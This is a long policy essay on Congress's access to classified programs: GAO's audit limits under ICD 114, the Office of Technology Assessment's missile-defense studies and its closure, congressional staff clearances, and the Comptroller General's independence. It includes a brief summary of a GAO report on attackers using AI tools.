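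The subjects of the recommendations match the limits in the directive. The unclassified recommendations open in September 2025 dealt with clearances, secure rooms and the use of commercial satellite images. None addressed whether an intelligence agency's analysis was right or its collection worked. But only 13 of the 44 open recommendations were unclassified, and GAO may have addressed those questions in some of the other 31.

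### McClanahan's criticism

McClanahan thinks the DNI used the directive to put the agencies' old hard line in writing. He argued in 2022 that the clause on core activities lets GAO investigate only what the intelligence committees cannot, which "amounts to basically nothing". He repeated the argument in *Testimony Before the U.S. Senate Legislative Branch Appropriations Subcommittee* (McClanahan 2023).

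That reading goes too far. The committees' purview determines whether agencies may share such information only when GAO audits a core activity. Agencies may share it in other audits, and they evidently shared a good deal in the reviews of contractors and clearances.

His evidence about the CIA is stronger. Under the CIA's regulation, when GAO is working for an intelligence committee, the agency generally removes the restricted information from its answer to GAO and sends it directly to the committee. This counts against what a staff member of the House defense appropriations subcommittee argued in 2019, that no reform was necessary because agencies did not refuse GAO in such cases.

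The committee then has the records but not the auditors it had assigned to study them, so its staff must do the analysis themselves or it won't get done. GAO would be acting at the committee's request, with cleared staff, so the rule overrides the committee's choice of whom to trust with the work, though the CIA might reply that the committee is entitled to the secrets and GAO is not.

Dodaro's testimony supports part of McClanahan's case. When a congressman asked in 2018 whether GAO needed more support from Congress in dealing with intelligence agencies, Dodaro said yes. In 2019 he said that GAO had more difficulty when the request came from other committees, and that it could do more on management and on whether investments paid off. In 2020 he reported no change. These complaints were milder than in 2010, when he accused agencies of greatly impeding GAO's work. McClanahan concedes that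 the situation is minimally better than before.

McClanahan wants Congress to enact the provision it dropped in 2010.

### Whether the directive works as Congress intended

Defenders of ICD 114 can point out that Congress knew what it was giving up. Both chambers had passed stronger language, and they replaced it with a section that left the DNI in charge. Feinstein told the Senate that committees could take "whatever legislative or oversight actions they deem appropriate" once they had seen the directive. Congress has not since passed a law that overrides the directive. When it legislated on GAO and the DNI in 2022, it asked for a yearly list of recommendations rather than wider access.

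On this view, the directive opens management to auditors and leaves operations to the intelligence committees. It limits how many people know about a source but still lets GAO find contracts without justification and incorrect averages. The vacancies audit, the contractor audit and GAO's 139 recommendations would count as successes. The limits on core activities would too, because they protect the relationship the White House had set out to preserve.

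The argument explains the bargain convincingly, but it is less informative about what Congress wanted. Lawmakers gave up section 335 under threat of a veto, after almost six years without an intelligence authorization. Their later inaction is also weak evidence that they were satisfied, because any change to the rules would have to get past the intelligence committees and the President. Feinstein expected the directive to resolve the outstanding issues between GAO and the agencies. It resolved those over routine management, but the CIA's regulation and Dodaro's later testimony indicate that others remained.

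The directive appears never to have changed. The copy on the DNI's archive site in July 2026 carried only the original date, and McClanahan quoted the 2011 text as current in 2023. But the directive must be consistent with a chapter of the U.S. Code that the 2017 Act strengthened, and GAO could cite that change as a reason to revise the directive.

The decision would again rest with the DNI, who may amend the directive at any time after consulting the Comptroller General. An amendment could widen or narrow GAO's access. Congress would normally have 60 days' notice, but the DNI can shorten that period for reasons of national security.

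## The Office of Technology Assessment and what replaced it

GAO's audits under the 2011 directive dealt mainly with staffing, contracts and clearance data. Congress also has to decide whether to pay for technologies that may never work. From 1972 to 1995 a separate agency, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), advised Congress on such technologies. Since 2019 a science team at GAO has done similar work.

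Technology assessment is expert study of what a technology can do, what effects it will have and what the policy choices are. An auditor asks whether a program meets its stated aims, while an assessor asks whether those aims are technically possible. If the government is paying for a laser to shoot down missiles, an auditor may correctly find that the contracts are in order and the work is on schedule, even if nobody will ever build a laser powerful enough. To judge whether the laser is feasible, someone has to work through the physics and consider how an enemy would change its missiles in response.

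### How OTA worked

Congress created OTA because lawmakers got much of their technical advice from the agencies that were asking them for money. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* quotes Senator Edward Bartlett, who complained in 1963 that committees relied on "the very scientists who have conceived the program". The Technology Assessment Act of 1972 gave Congress its own experts, and OTA began work in January 1974.

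A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, governed the office. The chair alternated between chambers with each new Congress. The board appointed the director, decided which major studies went ahead and reviewed them before release. Most requests came from a committee's chair and ranking member together, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Assessment Process*.

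The 1972 act required executive agencies to give OTA the information it asked for, and OTA's board could subpoena witnesses and documents by majority vote. GAO has to sue an agency that refuses to hand over its records. Because the board was made up of sitting senators and representatives, its subpoena would have come closer to the formal demand from Congress that the judge in *Walker v. Cheney* found missing, although the board was not a committee of either chamber.

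A full study took one to two years. *Reassessing the Office of Technology* (Warner, 1984), a critical paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, put the average cost at $500,000 and the length at 200 to 300 pages. For each major study, OTA assembled an advisory panel of 12 to 20 people, including scientists, engineers and representatives of industry, labor and consumer groups. The panel usually met two or three times to suggest approaches and criticize drafts. OTA wanted a wide range of views and did not ask the panel to agree. As many as 75 to 100 outsiders might also review a draft before it went to the director and the board.

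OTA set out policy options and the probable effects of each, but it could not recommend one and left the choice to Congress. GAO, by contrast, recommends specific changes.

From 1985 Congress capped OTA's permanent staff at 143, but temporary employees brought the total to about 200. More than half of the research staff had doctorates. About 40 percent of them were temporary appointees recruited for particular studies, so OTA could take on a new subject without keeping a specialist in every field.

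### The 1984 paper on beam weapons

The hardest test of this method began in March 1983, when President Ronald Reagan called for research toward a defense that would eliminate the threat from nuclear missiles. The resulting program was named the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) and nicknamed "Star Wars". Much of the relevant information was classified, and the Defense Department, which ran the program, controlled most of it.

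OTA commissioned a first paper from Ashton Carter, a former employee who was then a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space*, Carter (1984) wrote that he had "full access to classified information" and to studies done for the executive branch. He and Peter Sharfman, who ran OTA's international security program, held clearances that let them attend briefings on the designs of specific nuclear weapons. According to Warner, no member's personal aide had such a high clearance, and only a handful of committee staff did. In October 1983 Carter spent three days at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, where scientists briefed him on Excalibur, an X-ray laser that would be powered by a nuclear explosion.

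Carter also thanked the CIA for its cooperation. He presumably wanted its views on Soviet missiles, the kind of information the CIA usually gave GAO too.

He published an unclassified paper and gave two reasons why it omitted nothing essential. First, the physics was well known, and experts had discussed many of the ideas for 20 years. Second, the designs were still too vague for secret details to make a difference. He accepted that this would not hold for a weapon in engineering development, whose properties are normally classified. An outsider can therefore judge a secret technology most easily at the start, before the government has spent much money on it.

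Carter's reasoning about rockets illustrates the method. Beam weapons were meant to destroy a missile while its engines were still burning, before it could release its warheads. The American MX missile burned for three minutes and reached an altitude of about 200 kilometers. Studies for the Defense Department showed that a missile of about the same size, with a quarter less payload, could finish burning in under a minute at 80 to 90 kilometers. The defense would have less than a third of the time to fire, and the atmosphere would block some kinds of beam. The Soviet Union could weaken the defense by building faster-burning rockets with somewhat smaller payloads.

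Carter concluded that the prospect of a perfect or nearly perfect defense was too remote to be a basis for national policy. He did not rule out a partial defense, but said its value depended on its purpose. The administration had not made that purpose clear, so there were no explicit technical standards for judging the program's progress. An auditor would therefore have had little to measure the program against, but Carter could still ask what each possible goal would require.

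### The Pentagon's objections

Senators Larry Pressler and Paul Tsongas of the Foreign Relations Committee had asked OTA to publish the paper in time for a hearing in April 1984. In March, Carter and Sharfman gave a draft to an official in the Army's missile defense office and asked whether it was accurate and whether any of it was sensitive. At a second meeting, on April 10, the official warned them that the draft contained sensitive material belonging to the Department of Energy and the SDI office. According to Warner, Carter and Sharfman did not ask either office to clear it. Pressler released the paper on April 24.

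The board had little chance to stop the paper. OTA classed it as a background paper, which did not need the board's approval, and it cost $29,700, just under the $30,000 the director could spend without asking. Board members received copies one day before the release, instead of the usual three or more.

On June 4 the Deputy Secretary of Defense, William Taft, asked OTA to withdraw the paper, which the department said contained "numerous errors" and "false conclusions". OTA's director, John Gibbons, sent the paper and the department's criticisms to three outside experts, who told him not to withdraw it. Warner objected that all three were unsympathetic to missile defense, though he gave evidence for only one, the physicist Charles Townes. A better objection is that Carter had thanked another reviewer, retired Air Force general Glenn Kent, for help with his research. The paper's critics had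 a stake in the dispute too, since one group of them worked for the SDI office.

The charge that Carter had leaked secrets was more serious. A Livermore scientist wrote to Senator Ted Stevens, a member of OTA's board, that the paper revealed ideas that had never appeared in open literature. Several senators wanted the FBI to investigate, but the bureau said it needed a request from the board or one of the agencies involved. The Defense Department reportedly did not want to ask, because it would have had to say publicly which passages were secret and admit that its own offices had coordinated badly. A Pentagon inquiry found nobody in the department "deliberately culpable".

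Warner's account is hostile but detailed, and it shows that the security review was careless. It remained unproved whether the paper gave away any real secrets. By November 1984, OTA and the Pentagon were drafting a standard procedure for clearing OTA documents that used sensitive defense information.

### The 1988 report

OTA's full assessment of missile defense followed in 1985 and was less dismissive of partial defenses. The Los Angeles Times' *Congressional Study Raises Questions on ‘Star Wars’* reported its conclusion that no system could protect the whole population, but one could force the Soviet Union to use more warheads against defended military targets. If the United States also changed how it deployed its missiles, a defense could save a "substantial fraction" of them from a first strike.

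Congress then used a budget law to order another study, in classified and unclassified versions. It wanted to know whether the system was feasible, whether it could survive an attack on itself and whether anyone could write its software. By then, unlike in 1985, the program had a design specific enough to examine. OTA's advisory panel had 18 members from universities, the weapons laboratories and companies such as Hughes and McDonnell Douglas, and OTA invited the SDI office's chief scientist to observe. A CIA officer took part in a workshop on how the Soviet Union might respond.

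The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988) concluded that, on optimistic assumptions, a first system might be ready between 1995 and 2000. Such a system might destroy anywhere from a few Soviet warheads to a "modest fraction" of those in an attack by land-based intercontinental missiles. Nuclear weapons fired at its satellites would seriously threaten it. Nobody could test its software realistically without a real attack, and *Letter to William H. Webster from John H. Gibbons* (1988) told the CIA's director that this made dependable software "a formidable challenge".

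Reading the program's own analyses revealed that the SDI office and its contractors had not seriously studied what would happen if both countries put comparable defenses in space. Such a situation might reward whichever side first attacked the other's satellites. Officials would have had little reason to mention this gap at a hearing.

OTA gave Congress the classified version of its report at the end of August 1987, then had to agree with the Defense Department on what the public could read. OTA wrote that the wheels of bureaucracy turned "very slowly—when they turned at all". The SDI office intervened in late November, and staff from both offices revised the whole report until they considered it unclassified. By the end of March 1988, the department had agreed to release everything except the last three chapters.

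Those chapters covered the ways an enemy might defeat the system. OTA said they contained no specific detail that would help an adversary, and that withholding them "stifles rational public debate". It printed their tables of contents and put their main conclusions in the summary. The public could therefore read that the satellites were vulnerable, but outside physicists could not check the reasoning. Survivability was one of the questions Congress had asked OTA to answer. Members and staff with the necessary clearances already had the full analysis.

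The public version came out in June 1988, about nine months after the classified one. In an editorial that April, *Catastrophic Failure*, the Los Angeles Times accused the Pentagon of holding the report back because it disliked the conclusions. According to OTA, the office that ran SDI broke the deadlock and supplied information to update the report, even though it had the most to lose from the conclusions, while others in the department resisted. The Pentagon also complained that some of the report's criticisms relied on old information, although its own review had made that problem worse.

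The two disputes had different effects on what Congress knew. In 1984 OTA published quickly and then had to answer accusations of leaking. In 1988 it went through a proper review and had to leave three chapters out of the public version, but Congress got the whole study before the review began. Vary Coates thought OTA only occasionally had a clear effect on a decision or program, and she cited the Star Wars controversy as one such case (Coates, in *Can The Office Of Technology Assessment Be Privatized?*).

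### Why Congress closed it

Republicans won control of both chambers in the 1994 elections and began cutting Congress's own budget. OTA was an easy target, since few of the new members knew its work. Its appropriation for fiscal year 1995 was $21.3 million, after a cut of $0.7 million. Gibbons, who had left OTA in 1993 to become President Clinton's science adviser, explained its weakness to the New York Times: "If you belong to everyone, you belong to no one" (Leary 1995, *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors*).

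The main argument for closure was duplication. Representative Ron Packard, who managed the bill, granted that OTA had "good, solid professionals" but said GAO and the Congressional Research Service could do the same work, as could the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the government. Senator Daniel Inouye replied that GAO was an organization of auditors and accountants, "not scientists". He exaggerated, since GAO had been recruiting scientists for 20 years, but the published summaries of its audits of secret weapons programs in those years cover money, management and security, not whether a design was physically possible. Jon Peha, a Carnegie Mellon professor, later pointed out that the National Academies usually seek a consensus on what Congress should do, while many members want a reliable account of their options.

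Critics also said OTA was too slow. Representative Robert Walker complained that its reports often arrived after Congress had already decided. OTA's last director, Roger Herdman, admitted that this sometimes happened but said his staff gave committees interim reports and testimony on request. OTA was not always to blame for the delay, as the Pentagon's review of the 1988 report had shown.

The third complaint was bias. In 1988 Senator Jesse Helms had called OTA "obsessed" with proving that missile defense was wrongheaded and dangerous. Representative Rush Holt defended OTA in 2016, saying that it could see the technology would not work as its backers claimed, "so they said so". The policy analyst Richard Sclove made the subtler criticism that no assessment can be wholly objective because someone has to decide which questions matter. The missile defense studies support him, because two of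 them could both be right about the technology and still give different impressions of the program. Carter's first conclusion was about perfect protection, which made the program look hopeless, while the 1985 study found some value in protecting missile silos.

The dispute over missile defense may have contributed to OTA's closure by hurting its reputation among other Republicans, but it did not turn Stevens or Senator Orrin Hatch, both Republicans, against the office. In 1984 Stevens had warned that by taking up such partisan subjects Gibbons might be "setting the stage for the destruction" of OTA. Hatch had asked the Ethics Committee to investigate the Carter paper. In 1995 both men helped lead the effort to save the office, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Annual Report to the Congress* (1996).

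In the House, Amo Houghton, the Republican who chaired OTA's board, proposed moving most of its money and analysts to the Congressional Research Service. His amendment would have cut about 50 of 190 jobs and reduced the budget from $22 million to $15 million. The Congressional Research Service writes that the amendment failed, but it also quotes a report in which a Senate committee wrote that the House had adopted such a transfer. The committee opposed the transfer because it thought a merger would "substantially harm" the research service. Neither the transfer nor Senate amendments to keep OTA funded became law. Senator Edward Kennedy, the board's vice chairman, wrote that OTA's supporters had come up "a few votes short".

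OTA closed at the end of September 1995. Its staff rushed to finish what they could, but several large studies were too far from completion, including one on weapons of mass destruction in the hands of terrorists or small states.

### GAO's science team

Congress at first relied more on the National Academies, but this soon faded, according to one analysis cited by the Congressional Research Service. In 2001 Congress set aside up to $500,000 of GAO's money for a trial technology assessment. GAO chose to study biometrics for border control, which identifies travelers by features such as fingerprints. It followed its usual audit procedures and also took advice from 35 outside experts at two meetings organized through the National Academies. GAO published the report in November 2002.

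GAO produced only 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, while OTA had completed 15 to 20 full reports in a single year. In 2019, at the direction of Congress, GAO created its Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team. The team started with 49 analysts, and GAO announced plans for 140, close to OTA's old permanent staff of 143. Whether GAO can keep a team of that size depends on its own budget.

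GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity*, published on November 20, 2026, found that AI had increased the speed, scale and precision of cyberattacks. It also identified a trend toward agentic AI, which can carry out several stages of an attack with little human input. In one June 2026 incident, attackers had used several AI agents to find new techniques in security research, try them against security products and report the results. In another, in February, an attacker with little skill had used commercial AI services and stolen passwords to break into several devices.

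Defenders also use AI, but GAO found that they had trouble testing the tools and lacked data and guidance on how to use them. GAO offered policy options, including more AI testing environments and ways to govern AI so that organizations can safely adopt it for cybersecurity. These options make the report more like OTA's work than an ordinary audit.

GAO drew its two examples of attacks from industry reporting, which is a reasonable way to survey a threat that companies see every day but required no access to a secret system. In its missile defense studies, OTA assessed whether one government program could do what its sponsors hoped, and it had to see the program's classified work to do so.

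OTA answered to a board of legislators who approved each major study, while GAO's team answers to the Comptroller General. This protects the team from members of Congress who dislike a subject, but it also means that no bipartisan group of senators and representatives has backed its work. OTA had its own statute, but as of 2020 Congress had never given GAO specific statutory authority for technology assessment and had instead guided it through reports accompanying spending bills.

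GAO's team has one clear advantage over OTA, because GAO's auditors can later check whether a program has overcome the problems an assessment identified. OTA had no comparable system for following up.

### Attempts to bring OTA back

Congress defunded OTA in 1995 but did not repeal the 1972 act that created it. To reopen the office, Congress would only have to appropriate funds and appoint a new board and advisory council. The act would again require agencies to give OTA information, and would allow OTA to withhold a study from the public when national security law requires it.

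Supporters have tried several times to revive OTA. In 2019 the House included $6 million for it in its spending bill for the next fiscal year. That was enough for a small start, but less than a fifth of OTA's 1995 funding, adjusted for inflation. The final law included no money for OTA.

Congress had meanwhile ordered a study of whether it needed a separate science adviser. The National Academy of Public Administration, which conducted the study, recommended strengthening GAO and the Congressional Research Service and creating an office for a congressional science and technology adviser, with a council to coordinate the work. It did not evaluate reopening OTA, because Congress had been building up GAO's capacity since 2002, so the study offers no evidence that GAO's team is a better choice than a revived OTA.

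Complaints that OTA was biased also continued after the office closed. A 2004 article in *The New Atlantis* called perceived bias the most significant reason for Republican opposition to reviving OTA. No attempt to revive it had succeeded by April 2020, when the Congressional Research Service reviewed the options.

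## Security clearances and Congress's shortage of cleared technical staff

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had staff with clearances high enough to study secret weapons, and Congress lost them when it closed the office in 1995. Committees can still hire engineers, but before an engineer can help a committee with a secret program, the executive branch has to grant a clearance and the program's managers have to agree to give the engineer access.

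### Clearance, approval, admission and skill

To be useful on a secret program, an aide needs a clearance, approval for sensitive compartmented information (SCI), admission to the particular program, and the skill to understand the material. A clearance investigation does not test for that skill. The Defense Department or the intelligence agencies decide on SCI approval, and the people who run a program usually decide whom to admit.

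Suppose a Senate committee hires an engineer who spent ten years designing missile guidance systems. At the chair's request, the Defense Department investigates her, gives her a Top Secret clearance and approves her for SCI. The committee then wants her to read test results for a new missile that the Air Force is building as a special access program. The program office replies that she is not on its access list and that a briefing for the chair will meet the committee's needs. The chair has to judge the briefing without her help, even though she is cleared and could interpret the results better than anyone else on the committee.

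Congress and the executive branch disagree about who decides whether a congressional aide needs to know something, according to *A Primer on Congressional Staff Clearances*, published in 2020 by the watchdog group POGO. Congressional rules leave the decision to the aide's office, while the executive branch holds that it belongs to the agency where the information originated. Because the agency holds the information, its view will normally prevail unless the committee is ready to fight over it. Even reformers have not tried to change this. When Senator Chris Murphy proposed SCI approval for more Senate aides in 2019, his text, which POGO reprints, specified that agencies would keep their role in determining need to know.

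### Who gets a clearance and who decides

According to POGO, members of Congress need no clearance because their constitutional office entitles them to classified information. House members swear an oath once in each Congress not to disclose it without authority, but senators are not required to do so.

The entitlement doesn't give members access to all classified information. According to the Congressional Research Service, the House Intelligence Committee can refuse a request from a member outside the committee, or offer a briefing instead of the documents. The committee also decides whether that member may take notes or bring a cleared aide. For some covert operations, the executive branch may inform only eight members of Congress: the two party leaders in each chamber and the senior member of each party on each intelligence committee.

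Congressional staff need security clearances, but Congress cannot grant them. Members decide which jobs in their offices require one, and committee chairs decide for their committees. They send the request to the chamber's security office, and an executive agency then investigates the applicant and decides whether to grant the clearance. POGO believes this agency also pays. The aide must sign a nondisclosure agreement and attend a security briefing before seeing classified information.

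Congressional staff can wait a year or more for a clearance decision, according to *Policy Proposals to Consider for Inclusion in the FY 2027 Appropriations Bills* (2026), a set of requests from the American Governance Institute, an advocacy group. Executive branch employees can sometimes get an interim clearance while they wait, but congressional staff cannot. An engineer who joins a House committee at the start of a new Congress may therefore not get a clearance until that Congress is half over.

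The House and Senate have different security clearance limits for personal staff, the aides who work in a member's own office. The table draws on the Congressional Research Service's account, The Hill's *Senators’ personal office staffers to get top security clearance* (2021) and First Branch Forecast (2023), a newsletter about Congress.

| Rule | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared aides in a member's own office | Two | Two, plus one more for senators on any of five national security committees and subcommittees |
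| SCI approval for personal aides | None | One aide per senator since 2021, on top of the earlier limits |
| Personal designees on the Intelligence Committee's staff | Speaker and minority leader only | Every member of the committee |

A party leader in the Senate can also waive the limits on cleared aides for a particular senator. The designee positions in the last row date from October 2004, when the Senate voted 79 to 6 to let each member of its Intelligence Committee choose one committee employee to work for that senator alone.

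The SCI rule is the main change since POGO wrote its primer. For more than 30 years, only Senate staff who worked for party leaders or certain committees could hold SCI approval. Murphy led the campaign to widen access, and Majority Leader Chuck Schumer announced the new rule in November 2021. The Congressional Research Service's May 2026 report relies on a 2020 Senate manual and omits the change, but the American Governance Institute described the new rule as in force in March 2026.

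The House has not followed, and its personal aides can't hold SCI approval for their congressional work even if they already have it from the military reserves. The ban also covers anyone whom a committee shares with a member's office, so a House committee that wanted an engineer with SCI approval would have to be the engineer's only congressional employer. The House Armed Services Committee does let each of its members designate a personal aide with a Top Secret clearance to see the committee's classified material, though not SCI.

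The Senate has long made an exception for one technical subject, nuclear weapons. Personal aides can get a "Q" clearance, which covers weapon design and manufacture, if the senator's committee or home state has a stake in the Energy Department's nuclear work. POGO's *Senate Should Expand Capacity to Conduct Oversight Over Classified Programs*, testimony from before the 2021 change, cites this exception as a precedent. At the time, even personal aides who qualified for a "Q" clearance could not be cleared to read sensitive intelligence reports.

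The executive branch can also take a clearance away. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the DNI, revoked the clearances of 37 current and former officials whom the administration accused of politicizing intelligence (Axios, *Trump administration revokes security clearances of 37 U.S. officials*, 2025). One of them was Maher Bitar, who had taken part in President Trump's first impeachment and was by then national security adviser to Senator Adam Schiff (The Washington Times, 2025). Senator Mark Warner called the revocations "a reckless abuse of the security clearance process" in *Statement of Senate Intel Vice Chairman On Director Gabbard's Abuse and Politicization* (2025). Whether or not the revocations were justified, an official whom the Senate oversees had decided what a senator's adviser could read. An engineer whose findings embarrassed an agency could reasonably worry about losing a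 clearance too.

### How many cleared staff Congress has

The House restrictions go back to the late 1970s, when the Director of Central Intelligence, Stansfield Turner, and Speaker Tip O'Neill agreed on how many personal aides could have clearances. The agreement was part of an effort to reduce the number of cleared people throughout the government. Their 1978 correspondence contains one of the few counts of cleared staff for all of Congress, including GAO and the other support agencies. It lists 431 staff with clearances for compartmented material and another 591 with Secret or Top Secret clearances. The number of cleared people in the executive branch has since grown, according to POGO.

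In April 2019, 637 Senate staff had active clearances, and 284 of them had both a Top Secret clearance and SCI approval. Only 37 of the 100 senators had an aide who could see SCI, because the approvals were concentrated in a few committees and leadership offices. The 2021 rule gave the other senators the right to request SCI approval for an aide, so these figures are now out of date.

POGO compares the Senate's numbers with the 1.19 million federal employees and contractors who held Top Secret clearances and had access to classified information in October 2017. That is about 1,900 people for every cleared Senate staffer. The ratio exaggerates the shortage, because many of those people build, operate or guard things, and Congress needs far fewer people to oversee them. Better evidence of a shortage is that 63 senators had no aide who could read SCI.

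No public count of cleared staff exists for the House. In 2019 its appropriators asked the Sergeant at Arms, who runs House security, for an unclassified report on how long clearances take. The office marked the report as controlled information, which limited its release, according to the American Governance Institute. Representatives Susan Davis and Derek Kilmer proposed an amendment to have the government publish the number of cleared staff in each chamber and at GAO every year, but the House did not allow a vote on it.

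### Scientists, engineers and fellows

The published figures count Senate staff by clearance level but not by profession, so they don't show how many of the 284 people with SCI approval in 2019 were engineers or had other technical training. A committee that oversees a secret technical program needs staff with both the approval and training in the right field.

Some of the scientists and engineers in Congress are fellows, paid by an outside sponsor to work in an office for a limited period. House offices have used fellows since the 1950s. The Senate publishes a list of outside sponsors and requires fellows to disclose their outside pay. The House publishes no central record of its fellows or their sponsors, and the Congressional Research Service's partial list is not public. Individual sponsors may publish their own numbers, but these would not give a full count of House fellows, or of those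 with technical training.

Fellows are also badly placed to work on a secret program. According to POGO, House staff must be on the payroll of the office that requests their clearance, which seems to exclude fellows paid by an outside sponsor. A clearance that takes a year could also arrive after the fellow has left. A fellow from an executive agency may already be cleared, and each senator may have one such fellow or official on loan. But that person may expect to return to the agency and may be reluctant to criticize its programs.

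Outside sponsors create a different conflict of interest. In a narrow technical field, a fellow's sponsor could easily be a contractor on the program or a contractor's competitor. The House Ethics Committee bars offices from giving fellows work that benefits their sponsors, but POGO found in 2018 that Congress had not consistently enforced its ethics rules for fellows.

### The intelligence committees' own experts

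The Senate Intelligence Committee created its own permanent staff of expert auditors in 1988 to review covert action and other intelligence work. MuckRock quotes a description of the staff as "a credible independent arm". The committee's report on 1989 and 1990 mentions the staff's audits alongside a quarterly review of every covert action program. Because the auditors worked for the committee, they did not have to argue, as GAO did, that they were entitled to intelligence records.

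The committee never had many full-time auditors. It had three between 1999 and 2001, and still had three in 2005. Even if they were all as capable as the early auditors Ott remembered, three people could examine only one or two programs closely at a time and would have had to leave most of the intelligence budget unexamined.

In January 2005 the committee dismissed all three auditors. Some later accounts don't specify which committee it was, but OODA Loop (2005), summarizing a news report from that month, identifies it as the Senate's. The committee also dismissed its general counsel and two support staff in what the summary describes as a Republican shakeup that alarmed some Democrats. MuckRock's account suggests the committee then replaced the auditors.

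A similar episode in the House involved spending investigators rather than auditors of intelligence programs. *Spending Investigators Speak After Dismissal* (Jennings, 2006) reports that on October 16, 2006, Jerry Lewis, the chairman of the House Appropriations Committee, dismissed 60 contract investigators from a team that had looked into government spending for 60 years. The investigators said they had found billions of dollars in possible savings every year, especially in defense, while the committee's spokesman said their recent work had "not been that good". *House investigators fired* (Dimsdale, 2006) reports that they specialized in fraudulent spending, including money for recovery from Hurricane Katrina.

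The reasons for the dismissals are disputed, but in both cases a committee's leaders could remove an entire team of investigators at once. This is a serious weakness in a committee's own auditors, who, unlike GAO's, work for the chair. A chair from the president's party may not want a damaging report about a secret program.

Auditors are not necessarily engineers. For technical questions, a committee can bring in outside scientists, since the Senate lets consultants see classified material if they meet the same security requirements as staff. In the late 1990s the Senate Intelligence Committee set up a Technical Advisory Group of outside experts for this purpose. Such advisers can know a field far better than any permanent aide, and a chair has less power over them because they have careers elsewhere. But they work part-time and see only what the committee can obtain. In a specialized field,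 many of the best-qualified people will also have worked for the program or its contractors.

### Few cleared staff or more

Both chambers' policy is to keep staff clearances to "the absolute minimum required" because of the risk of leaks. Congressional staff have leaked secrets before, as ClearanceJobs (2021), a news site for people with clearances, pointed out when the Senate was considering its new rule. Sean Bigley, a lawyer who handles clearance cases, told the site that the staff of a handful of committees do the vast majority of Congress's classified work. If he is right, clearing other staff adds risk for little benefit. Murphy's main opponent was Mitch McConnell, then the majority leader, according to Bloomberg Government's *Classified Access Opposed by McConnell Gets Renewed Senate Push*.

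Foreign spies are also part of the risk. A congressional office is more open than an intelligence agency, and its staff may know less about how foreign intelligence services recruit people. POGO, which wants more cleared staff, also wants them to have the kind of counterintelligence training that intelligence agencies give their employees. In April 2026, Representative Pat Fallon introduced a resolution that would require such training in every Congress for House members and for all staff who see classified information. Anyone who did not complete it would lose access, according to Congress.wiki (2026).

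One argument for more cleared staff is that senators vote on dozens of subjects and depend on aides to read the material first. Under the U.S. Code, as reproduced by Civic Source, a Senate committee may exclude aides without the right clearance whenever it discusses classified material. The senator can still attend but has nobody to help interpret what the officials said. In most fields, outside experts and advocacy groups can make up for a shortage of staff, but POGO argues that they cannot for classified programs. The amount of information that agencies classified as Top Secret or above more than tripled between 2007 and 2017, so an aide with only a Secret clearance misses more than before.

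First Branch Forecast goes further and accuses officials of trying to avoid hard questions by briefing Congress at classification levels that exclude most staff. It adds that the intelligence committees like the arrangement because members without expert aides are easier to persuade. The newsletter offers no evidence of motive.

Much of the public information comes from people who want to change the rules. Daniel Schuman, a co-author of POGO's primer, also runs the American Governance Institute, so the two groups' agreement should not count as independent confirmation. But the basic figures are not in dispute. Murphy gave Bloomberg Government nearly the same figures, and the Congressional Research Service confirms the House limits.

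Cost is a poor argument against more clearances. According to POGO, the Congressional Budget Office found that a proposal much like the Senate's later rule would have "no budgetary impact".

The argument about leaks is stronger, but it applies more to who gets access to particular secrets than to who holds a clearance. First Branch Forecast's *Senate Personal Offices Now Allowed a Staffer With TS/SCI Clearance* (2021) stressed that an aide who is eligible for SCI sees none of it until an agency accepts that he or she needs to know. If every senator used the new rule to clear an aide, the Senate would gain at most 100 people with SCI approval. POGO thinks that more than 100,000 people in the executive branch probably have it already. The danger to a particular secret depends mainly on how many people have access to it, and the agencies still control that.

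More clearances can do only so much for oversight, because an aide with SCI approval who is on no program's access list can attend general intelligence briefings but can't check a program. Most members' offices also have little reason to give their one cleared position to a specialist, since the aide has to cover everything from troop deployments to cyberattacks. The 2021 rule probably gave many senators a better-informed adviser on national security, but it did much less to ease the shortage of people who can judge whether a secret technology works.

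For that, a committee would do better with a few engineers of its own, hired for their knowledge of the field and admitted with the program's agreement. Giving three or four more people access would add little to the risk of a leak, so someone who takes the security case for restricting access seriously could accept it. POGO and other advocates of wider access have concentrated on eligibility for clearances, which Congress can partly settle through its own rules, but the program office could still refuse to admit engineers who were eligible.

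## The independence, budget and staffing of the GAO

A committee chair can dismiss the committee's own auditors but not GAO's, who answer to the Comptroller General. Their independence therefore depends heavily on how that official gets and keeps the job.

An auditor is independent if nobody with a stake in the audit can change its conclusions by hiring, firing, paying or directing the auditor. The President appoints the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, but only Congress can remove that person from office. Congress also funds GAO and chooses nearly all its work. GAO is therefore much more independent of the executive branch than of Congress.

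The Comptroller General's choices still affect every audit. Staff can ask an agency for a record, but the Comptroller General decides whether to send a demand letter, report a refusal to Congress or sue.

### Appointment and removal

The President appoints the Comptroller General with the Senate's consent under the U.S. Code's *Title 31—Money and Finance*. The 15-year term outlasts any presidency, and because the law forbids reappointment, a Comptroller General has no reason to seek a president's favor to win a second term.

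When the post of Comptroller General is vacant, a commission of ten members of Congress recommends at least three people to the President, who may ask for more names. The commission consists of the Speaker of the House, the president pro tempore of the Senate, the majority and minority leaders of both chambers, and the chair and ranking member of each chamber's main oversight committee. A party that controls both chambers therefore normally has six of the ten seats. The law doesn't specify whether the commission must meet, how it votes or whether the President has to choose from its list.

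Congress can remove a Comptroller General by impeachment or by a joint resolution after a hearing. A joint resolution requires specific grounds, such as permanent disability, inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The President can veto the resolution, and Congress then needs two-thirds of each chamber to override the veto. These rules make it hard to remove a Comptroller General, whether that person has angered the President or is too close to the President.

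The Supreme Court considered what these rules imply in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), when Charles Bowsher was Comptroller General. A 1985 law had set yearly limits on the budget deficit. If the deficit was going to exceed a limit, the Comptroller General specified spending cuts and the President had to order them. The Court struck down this arrangement by seven votes to two. Five of the seven justices reasoned that the Comptroller General was carrying out a law, which is an executive task, and that Congress may not control an officer who does so. They thought Congress controlled him because it could remove him. Justice Byron White dissented, arguing that the removal power was too hard to use to give Congress much control.

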